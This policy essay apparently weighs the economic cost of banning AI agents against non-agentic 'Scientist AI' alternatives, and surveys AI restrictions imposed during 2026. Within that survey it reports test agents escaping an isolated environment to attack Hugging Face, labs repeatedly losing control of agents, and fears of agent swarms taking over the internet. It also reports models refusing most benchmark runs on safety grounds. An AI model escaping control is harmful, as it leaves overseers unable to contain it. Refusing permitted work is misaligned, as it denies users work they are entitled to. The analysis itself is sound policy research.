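A law that let companies keep an agent only where no adequate alternative exists would require regulators to assess agents' work task by task. Estimating the losses from a ban requires the same assessment, because non-agentic systems do some kinds of work well and others poorly. They already handle a good deal of forecasting and diagnosis. They could take over part of scientific research, but much less of the work in software, offices, armies and cybersecurity, where most of the value comes from carrying out long series of actions.

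### Five kinds of work

The ratings in the last column are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these shares.

| Kind of work | What a non-agentic system can supply | What people would have to do without agents | Share of agents' value it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and diagnosis | Forecasts, risk estimates, readings of scans | Decide how to respond | High |
| Scientific discovery | Hypotheses, predicted results, advice on which experiment to run | Run the experiments | Medium to high |
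| Software | Suggested code, estimates of whether it will work | Run, test and correct the code, often many times | Low to medium |
| Office tasks | Drafts, answers, warnings about likely errors | Send, book, file, pay and follow up | Low |
| Military and cyber operations | Intelligence, warnings, lists of weaknesses | Respond, sometimes within seconds | Low |

Meteorologists use AI models to forecast hurricanes, and radiologists use them to look for cancer in mammograms. These models don't need goals or the power to act. Someone still has to decide whether to evacuate a town or order a biopsy, but an agent would add little, because that decision takes little time compared with the storm's approach or the patient's wait for an appointment.

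Prediction is also a large part of science. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI systems predict the results of laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The outcome stays hidden until the system has answered, so it can't recall a published result. A system that predicted well could let a laboratory skip experiments that are likely to fail, though people would still have to run the rest.

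Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their benchmark runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. The other eleven configurations all have scores on the same 94 tasks, but only 28 tasks have scores from all thirteen.

Scientist AI would face the same conflict between safety and usefulness. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. A chemist working on an antidote might need to ask the same question. A strict guardrail would therefore make Scientist AI less useful in medicine, where it otherwise looks strongest.

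Agents are harder to replace in software development. Scientist AI could estimate the probability that a program works, but someone still has to write it. An ordinary language model can do that without acting as an agent, but then a programmer has to run the code, read the error messages and ask for a correction, perhaps hundreds of times. Agents do this themselves, and they now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

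How much of this benefit would remain under a ban depends on how long people take to carry out each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a programmer eight hours by hand. An agent does it in 200 steps, and the programmer then spends ten minutes checking the result, which saves 470 minutes. Without the agent, the programmer could carry out the same 200 steps as a non-agentic system suggested them. At one minute a step, this would save 280 minutes, or 60% of what the agent saved. At two minutes a step, it would save 80 minutes, or 17%.

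*AI Safety* gives the example of putting Scientist AI at the centre of an agent that installs software patches. A strict ban would cover the whole arrangement, so the design would not avoid this problem.

The steps in an office task may each be easy, but an agent is valuable because it saves a worker from doing them. A system that drafts an email to a supplier but can't send it, read the reply or pay the invoice leaves a worker with much of the job. General knowledge doesn't give a model the skills to carry out these steps. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page. Developers had to give the models a lot of extra training to fix this.

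Military and cyber operations depend most on speed. A predictor could warn a hospital that someone is probably breaking into its network, but an attacking agent might finish before anyone approved a response. Part of the loss from giving up agents in these operations comes from rivals keeping theirs, which the earlier model includes separately as R. Only the rest, such as the loss of agents that protect companies from ordinary criminals, belongs in C.

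### Why agents tend to win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tool AIs will lose to agents because agents are worth more to their users and learn better.

The economic argument starts with the time people take. If human approval accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the system's speed. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for more of the delay, and removing that person becomes more valuable. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

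Gwern adds that customers want results, and that advice is only a substitute for them. A driver with good directions would rather get to the destination without having to drive.

The learning argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures to find the melting point to within a degree. If it could choose each temperature, it could halve the remaining range every time and would need about ten. Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by copying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. There is also a logical argument that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act.

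Contrary to Gwern's essay, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency. So far the market has favoured agents, as Gwern expected. AI companies are building them because users want them and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

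The learning argument has held up less well. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this kind of training works better than reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards. Many of the "actions" in Gwern's essay happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. A ban on agents that act in the world could allow these, so non-agentic systems could keep some of agents' advantage.

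For the funder, the main limitation is that Gwern explains which system customers would choose but not how much they would lose without it. An agent would win the market whether it was 5% better than the best tool or ten times better, but customers would lose very little from a ban in the first case and a great deal in the second.

### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main result, released in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is a mathematical limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail, it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount.

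The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal ones. Let F be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let M be the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then, at every stage of training:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ M × F

If F were one in a billion and M were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If M were instead a billion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would provide no reassurance. The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think both F and M are small.

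The case for a small F is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit together. The paper's example is a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

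The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the fraction of dangerous predictors could then be much closer to 1%.

M should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it could favour the dangerous predictors only by accident. The safety argument also requires neutral data and starting assumptions, and a guardrail that keeps the total risk low over a long series of answers, even when each answer looks acceptable by itself.

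Nobody can calculate F or M directly. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that F is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover how useful the predictor would be. The paper includes a separate argument that the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones with enough data and computing power, but no estimate of how much is enough.

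Experiments would have to settle how much of agents' work non-agentic systems could do, and LawZero has little experimental evidence yet. The one experiment on its *Research* page tested existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. The result is relevant to whether an AI could notice that it was in training, but the experiment did not test a Scientist AI.

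Bengio plans two kinds of demonstration. The first is to train small models from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size and training data. The second is to retrain a larger existing model partly with the new method, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. LawZero has already had difficulty with the second approach because most of the freely available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind. Their developers had probably fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the Scientist AI method had made a model less capable.

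Money limits what LawZero can try. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by that August. In April 2026 Bengio still put the total from philanthropy at about US$35 million. The government funding that followed in September is much larger, at up to C$300 million according to LawZero (2026), and is meant to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called LawZero's design an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents".

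Bengio thinks a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. C$300 million is less than 15% of US$2 billion. LawZero plans to use the proof of concept to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for the rest.

### Would it be as capable?

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be at least as capable as an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. It would use the same kinds of neural network, so its developers could adopt most of the improvements other companies make. He told 80,000 Hours that it should also reason better. Its arguments would consist of separate statements, each with its own probability, making false steps easier to catch. It would also look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. For example, judging a new bridge design requires knowing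 why bridges stand up, not just which ones did.

Wiblin was sceptical, because AI companies would presumably be investing in the method if it produced more capable systems. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in competing with one another to consider a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero has now published it. If his explanation is right, we should expect some of those companies to start trying the method.

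Even an honest predictor could be unhelpful on some subjects. Its verified facts would come mostly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements. On psychology or politics it would have to rely mainly on what people have claimed. If it could not work out good theories from those claims, it would often give probabilities close to 50%. Bengio considers this better than false confidence, and I agree in the case of a guardrail. But a company would learn almost nothing from such answers about whether customers would buy a new product.

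Another objection is that science requires action. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that laboratories whose AI can explore will always be ahead of one whose AI can't. It adds that observation alone cannot reveal causes. If coffee drinkers have more heart attacks, for example, an experiment could show whether coffee causes them or whether smokers just drink more coffee.

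This objection is weaker because the training data would include the results of experiments that people have already run. Bengio adds that a good predictor can estimate how much scientists would learn from each possible experiment, so they could choose the most informative one and run it themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also allows outside software to search databases or run code for the predictor, but only to answer the current question more accurately. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a predictor combined with such software counted as an agent.

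Using a predictor would still add a delay, because developers would have to give it the results or retrain it after each experiment. The delay would hardly matter in drug development, where a trial can take years, but it would matter much more in fields where an experiment is a computer program that runs in seconds, including AI research.

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, critics also argue that Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because the most advanced AI is improving quickly and is expensive to match. Bengio says the work will not take a decade, because it reuses much of what companies already do, but he does not guarantee that it will be fast enough.

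### Adding up the cost

The share *a* of agents' benefits that non-agentic systems could supply is an average over the five kinds of work, weighted by how much agents are worth in each. The table assumes, for illustration, that non-agentic systems could supply 80% of agents' value in prediction and science and 10% in the other three, and that agents are worth $100 billion a year in total.

| Kind of work | Share replaced | Agents' value if all five are equal | Amount replaced | Agents' value if most is in software | Amount replaced |
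|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and diagnosis | 80% | $20 billion | $16 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Scientific discovery | 80% | $20 billion | $16 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Software | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| Office tasks | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Military and cyber operations | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
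| Total | | $100 billion | $38 billion | $100 billion | $24 billion |

The alternative removes 38% of the cost of a ban if the five kinds of work are equally valuable, but only 24% if most of the value is in software. Both figures are well below the 60% in the earlier examples. In the example where the government's estimate of the harm could be anything up to $111 billion, removing 60% of the cost raised the chance of a ban from 10% to 64%. Removing 38% would raise it to 44%, and removing 24% to 32%.

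The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Where a predictor already does a job well, few people will pay extra for an agent, so agents add little value there. A ban on agents would not take away hurricane forecasts or mammogram readings, so these should not be counted as losses. Most of the loss from a ban must therefore come from work that predictors do badly.

This affects which research a funder should support. In the software-heavy case, raising the share of agents' value that non-agentic systems replace in prediction and science from 80% to 100% would save another $4 billion a year. Raising the share in software from 10% to 30% would save $12 billion. A tool that let programmers check each suggested step in one minute instead of two might therefore reduce the cost of a ban more than a better scientific predictor would.

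The cost of banning agents can also rise even as non-agentic systems replace more dollars' worth of their work. Suppose that in a few years agents are worth $260 billion a year in software and still $10 billion in each of the other four kinds of work. If non-agentic systems could still do the same share of each kind of work, they would replace $44 billion of that value instead of $24 billion. But the remaining cost of a ban would grow from $76 billion to $256 billion, so a government would need to expect more than three times as much harm from agents before it restricted them.

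## Observation: what has triggered limits on AI systems so far

AI has only a short record for checking whether governments weigh the downsides of restricting a technology before they do it. But in 2026 there was a serious incident involving AI agents, and several limits were placed on AI systems. The people who imposed the limits usually gave reasons.

The table covers eight limits from that year. Four are binding, though two of those apply only to people who work for the state.

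| Limit | Binding? | Trigger | Cost to those limited | Available alternative | Is the alternative among the reported reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China tells state bodies and banks not to install the agent OpenClaw, March | Yes, for staff | Security worries as use spread | Staff lose an assistant | Chatbots, or working by hand | No |
| US Senate approves chatbots but not agents, spring | Yes, for staff | Worries about data security | Staff carry out more steps themselves | The approved chatbots | No |
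| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | No | Safety and security concerns | Lost ground to rivals | Its existing models | No |
| California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, November | Yes | Repeated incidents at roadworks | Different routes, possibly longer and dearer trips | Human drivers | No |
| California sues OpenAI, November | Only if a court agrees | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Penalties, monitoring, secure test sites | Safer testing | Yes |
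| OpenAI proposes industry-wide capability limits, November | No | Models becoming harder to monitor | Slower progress if safeguards lag | Existing models | No |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No | No specific incident | Lost ground to rivals | Its existing models | No |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps starts to apply, December | Yes | Fake sexual images | Little of value | None needed | Not needed |

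The binding limits all required society to give up fairly little, as the cost-driven view predicts. The EU's ban on apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images is the easiest to explain this way, because society loses almost nothing without them and lawmakers had no need to look for a substitute. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply.

### Offices that allow chatbots but not agents

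The US Senate has come closest to what supporters of non-agentic AI have in mind. Its sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, lets staff use Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The office has not authorised agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that a notice to staff suggested using Copilot to draft documents, summarise information and do research. The approved tools may not open Senate drives or email by themselves, so people still have to send the emails and file the documents.

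But the chatbots may have had nothing to do with the limit on agents. The Senate committee that oversees the sergeant at arms said the rules were meant to protect Senate data, and didn't attribute them to chatbots being good enough. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that the sergeant at arms has an incentive to "put the brakes on most things" to avoid blame when something goes wrong. The office doesn't bear the burden of the hours that staff lose. A limit can therefore seem to have little downside for the official who imposes it, even if it harms the organisation a lot. In that case, a better substitute would hardly affect the decision.

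A substitute might do more to help such a limit last. Senator Bernie Moreno complained about the Senate's "crazy rules" and hopes the chamber will let offices connect outside AI systems next year. He would have less reason to complain if chatbots did everything he wanted.

China has limited agents in a similar way. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw is an agent that clears inboxes, books restaurants and checks people in for flights. It is a security risk because it needs wide access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Some notices banned it and others only required prior approval, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

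At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Chinese officials restricted the agent where a leak would do the most damage and encouraged it elsewhere. They may have weighed the downsides of restricting the agent against the harm it could do, or security officials and economic planners may have wanted different things.

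Both countries imposed these limits without a disaster prompting them. But the limits are more like an employer's rules than a law, and an employer can set rules without holding a vote or overcoming industry opposition.

### Driverless cars on freeways

California's limit on Waymo binds a private business and covers a system that acts in the world without a human operator. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. In another incident that month, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

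Waymo had already tried to fix the problem voluntarily. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents happened despite these corrections. This fits the theory that voluntary precautions can hold off a binding rule only while they work.

The freeway ban may make Waymo's routes, journey times and prices less competitive with those of Lyft or Uber, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). But Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year, and it can still carry passengers on other roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Passengers in a hurry can also hire a human driver.

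The DMV's published reasons were the hazard and Waymo's failure to correct it. The DMV did not mention that human drivers were available, but it probably would not have acted so quickly if the ban had left people with no way to reach the airport. Officials may not mention an alternative that everybody takes for granted, so the lack of such mentions in the table is weak evidence that alternatives made no difference.

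### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California says in its complaint that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

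Congress had passed no binding limit on agents by early December, although on the crisis-driven view an incident like this should lead to restrictions. Several bills were circulating, but lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Voluntary measures came much sooner. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The technology site TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. Trump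 called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but his September essay suggests the break-in contributed to the policy behind it.

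These pauses affected future models, so customers kept their existing agents and the companies could slow down without asking anyone to accept a substitute. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved them.

The strongest legal response so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state's alternative is a safer way of testing agents, so OpenAI can go on building them even if California wins.

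Lawmakers have mostly looked for safeguards too. AP lists the leading federal proposals as safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch". In Kingdon's terms, these were the solutions people had ready when the policy window opened. A predictor that monitors agents would fit easily into such a package, but few lawmakers are looking for one meant to replace agents.

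### Reasons for not going further

Opponents of stronger limits have mainly argued in public about China, the economy and the benefits of AI. They have not emphasized the lack of a non-agentic alternative, although an alternative would weaken some of their arguments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. In the earlier model, these reasons correspond to R (the loss from rivals keeping agents), C (the benefits that people would give up), and *g* (the share of harm that safeguards remove). Research on non-agentic AI mainly addresses the second reason, and it could do so fairly well in Amodei's case because the benefits he stresses most are medical. But the other two reasons would remain, and a successful guardrail would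 strengthen the third.

Amodei already worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A one-in-three chance each year of $300 billion in damage would mean an expected loss of $100 billion a year, which is the cost of a ban in the earlier examples. Yet he opposes a pause, which suggests that neither more fear nor a cheaper ban would be enough to persuade him. He also heads a company that sells agents, so he has a great deal to lose from a pause.

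Trump's objections are mostly economic. AP reports that he has resisted measures that could hinder the AI industry because he considers the industry vital to global competition and the American stock market. A predictor built by a non-profit would do little to support the share prices of companies that sell agents.

Some people do argue against restrictions by pointing to the benefits that would be lost. A senior Democrat had said that lawmakers don't need to take heroin to know they should regulate it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR in response that "nobody thinks heroin has an upside to be preserved". An alternative that preserved the upside of agents would weaken this argument.

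AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that China has been one of the central arguments against sweeping limits. Critics of the companies disagree about how to answer it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States leads by enough to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Because this disagreement is about how much R matters and how to reduce it, a better predictor does not settle it.

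The United States has taken a small step towards reducing it. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country would propose a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Warnings would help both countries respond to an escaped agent but would not limit what either may build.

Fear of rivals has also led to restrictions. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). In October, a Homeland Security order barred civilian agencies from using products from the Chinese company DeepSeek because sensitive data might reach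 Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*).

The administration opposes regulation, but it was willing to impose an expensive limit when it thought the limit would protect an American advantage. Restricting agents at home might appear to give up that advantage. A non-agentic alternative would make such a restriction more likely only if officials believed the alternative would keep the country ahead.

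### Limits that would also catch predictors

The most ambitious American proposal would leave little room for advanced non-agentic AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Sanders justified the bill by saying that companies were losing control of their technology, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

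The bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence mainly by capability. The definition covers any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It makes no exception for systems that only answer questions. A Scientist AI as capable as Bengio hopes could therefore be illegal, even though it would have no goals and take no actions.

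Non-agentic AI can't make a ban easier to accept if the ban covers it too. Supporters of non-agentic AI would first have to persuade legislators to restrict autonomy instead of intelligence, as Bengio recommends in his theory of the three pillars. The phrase about easy modification would be another obstacle, because ordinary software can turn a predictor into an agent.

OpenAI's proposed limits raise a similar problem. The company suggests setting them partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity doesn't measure agency, so two models with the same score would reach a perplexity limit together, even if one only answered questions and the other could run a company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom.

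A non-agentic system might still be allowed past the limit more easily. OpenAI would let developers go further once they had shown adequate safeguards, and its first test would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A predictor that keeps no memory and takes no actions should be easier to monitor than an agent. The research would then affect which developers could continue once the limit applied, and perhaps how many companies were willing to accept it.

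The clearest official support for a non-agentic design is the Canadian and German funding for LawZero, which came two months after the break-in. Neither government made this funding part of a plan to restrict agents, as Barrett's work on treaties would lead us to expect.

### Too few cases and too little time

Congress may still respond to the break-in. The Democrats won control of both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and intend to put safeguards on AI. Some Republicans also support slowing its development. Nat Purser, who works on policy for an institute that wants mandatory audits of AI developers, told AP that federal rules looked more likely than a year earlier. But Trump can veto bills, and the parties still have to decide whether federal law should override state rules.

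Laws have followed other shocks at very different speeds. German legislators voted to close the country's reactors three months after Fukushima, while governments signed the Montreal Protocol more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Five months without a law is therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

The absence of a limit soon after an incident is weak evidence, especially if legislation is slow. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two theories. Under the first, a serious agent incident has a 60% chance of leading to a binding limit within five months. Under the second, the chance is 10%. If no limit follows in that time, the funder should lower the weight on the first theory from 50% to 31%. If legislation is slow and the chances are only 20% and 5%, the weight should fall only to 46%.

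The break-in was also a mild test of the crisis-driven view. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that automated AI research could produce swarms hundreds of times larger (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He and other former employees of AI companies warned about advanced AI again at a New York City Council hearing the following month (*AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, dpa-AFX, 2026). Legislators were hearing mostly about disasters that had not happened yet, unlike the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which people could see on television.

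Comparing Waymo with OpenAI does not isolate the effect of having an alternative either. Neither the roadwork incidents nor the break-in injured anyone, yet California barred Waymo from freeways within days and took four months to sue OpenAI. One difference is that human drivers could replace Waymo's cars, while most of the work of OpenAI's agents had no substitute. But the DMV also already had the power to restrict driverless cars, the danger was easy to understand, and nobody feared that restricting them would let China pull ahead. Any of these differences could explain why California acted faster against Waymo.

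## Valuing the research when it can change the odds

A funder can work out how much a change in the odds would matter before knowing how large it would be. Let p be the chance of a restriction, and score possible futures from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome anyone could reasonably hope for. R now stands for the average score of futures with a restriction (not, as before, for the loss from rivals' agents), and N for the average score of futures without one. The expected score is:

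pR + (1 − p)N

### What a fixed probability leaves out

Research on non-agentic AI could change all three quantities. If p′, R′ and N′ are the changes caused by a small amount of extra research, the expected score changes by about:

pR′ + (1 − p)N′ + p′(R − N)

The term pR′ is the hedging value of the research, which is what it adds if governments restrict agents, weighted by the chance that they do. The term (1 − p)N′ is what the research adds if agents stay legal, weighted by the chance that they do. The term p′(R − N) is the benefit of changing the chance of restriction. An estimate that treats this chance as fixed sets p′ to zero, so the term disappears.

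The table uses invented scores in which research raises R from 40 to 50.

| Case | Chance of restriction | R | N | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 10% | 40 | 30 | 31.0 | |
| Research, odds unchanged | 10% | 50 | 30 | 32.0 | 1.0 |
| Research raises the odds | 12% | 50 | 30 | 32.4 | 1.4 |
| Research lowers the odds | 5% | 50 | 30 | 31.0 | 0 |

The fixed-probability estimate is 1.0 in all three research cases. When the odds rise to 12%, two percentage points of probability move from futures that score 30 to futures that score 50, which adds 0.4. When the odds fall to 5%, five percentage points move the other way, which subtracts 1.0 and cancels the whole benefit.

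For a change as large as a whole grant, a funder should use the gap between R and N after the research. A funder who used the original scores of 40 and 30 would value the two extra percentage points at only 0.2.

The omission matters most when a restriction looks unlikely. If p started at 1%, the same research would have a hedging value of only 0.1, but raising p by two percentage points would still add 0.4. The fixed-probability estimate would leave out four-fifths of the gain.

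N′ also deserves more attention than it gets in the funder's original question. With p at 10%, an improvement in N counts nine times as much in the formula as an equal improvement in R. Suppose LawZero's guardrail makes legal agents safer and raises N from 30 to 32. Even if the guardrail also lowers the chance of a restriction to 5%, the expected score rises by 1.9. But if the guardrail only makes people feel safer, N stays at 30 and the gain is zero, as in the table.

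### If a restriction would make the world worse

The term p′(R − N) is negative when research makes a restriction more likely and the restriction does more harm than good. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause on AI imply that he thinks N is higher than R.

Suppose N is 40 and research raises R from 20 to 30. The hedging value is still 1.0, because a bad restriction does less damage when people have an alternative. But each extra percentage point in the probability of a restriction now lowers the expected value by 0.1. If the research raised that probability from 10% to 20%, the loss would cancel out the hedging value.

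The research can also change whether R or N is higher. If R starts at 25 and N at 30, a restriction is a mistake. If a good alternative then raises R to 35, the same restriction becomes worthwhile, and raising its probability from 10% to 12% adds 0.1 to the hedging value of 1.0. So a funder who opposes restrictions today might still want one to be more likely after the research succeeds.

"Restriction" covers several laws, and a single p can hide movement between them. Suppose that, after the research, a future with a ban on agents scores 50, one with licences scores 45 and one with neither scores 30. Better guardrails lower the chance of a ban from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of licences from 20% to 30%, leaving a 65% chance of neither. The changes in probability add 0.5 to the expected score:

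−0.05 × 50 + 0.10 × 45 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5

A funder who tracked only the chance of a ban would have counted these changes as a loss.

### Insurance and protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. A sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire, and safer wiring is self-protection. Non-agentic AI would be self-insurance because it would reduce what society loses under a restriction on agents. If it also made a beneficial restriction more likely, it would be self-protection against unrestricted agents.

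Farmers controlling weeds face almost the same mathematical problem. *Endogenous risk in weed control management* (Archer and Shogren, 1996) models a farmer who chooses both the type of herbicide and the dose. A higher dose saves more of the crop, but only if the treatment works, and rain can keep the farmer out of the fields until it is too late. Iowa corn growers had 16 days in which to apply one common mixture, but only eight for another. A more flexible herbicide raises the chance of success, as p′ does in the funder's formula, and a higher dose makes success more valuable, as R′ does.

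In Archer and Shogren's model, the farmer's best response to a higher chance of wet fields is a lower dose of a more flexible herbicide. The funder's formula leads to a similar conclusion. As p falls, the hedging value pR′ falls, but p′(R − N) may not. So the less likely a restriction looks, the stronger the case for work that might change the odds, such as demonstrations for lawmakers, over work that improves the alternative.

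Many precautions reduce both the chance and the size of a loss. *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection* (Lee, 1998) found that whether more cautious people spend more on such precautions depends partly on how quickly the spending reduces each. One reason they might not spend more is that a precaution can fail, leaving its buyer with the loss and less money. *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection* (Peter and Zhang, 2026) found that prudence, which in economics means a preference for keeping reserves against an uncertain future, reduces the best amount to spend on these precautions. Risk aversion also reduces that amount when the probability of loss is above a certain threshold, but increases it below that threshold. A cautious funder therefore can't assume that caution means funding more research.

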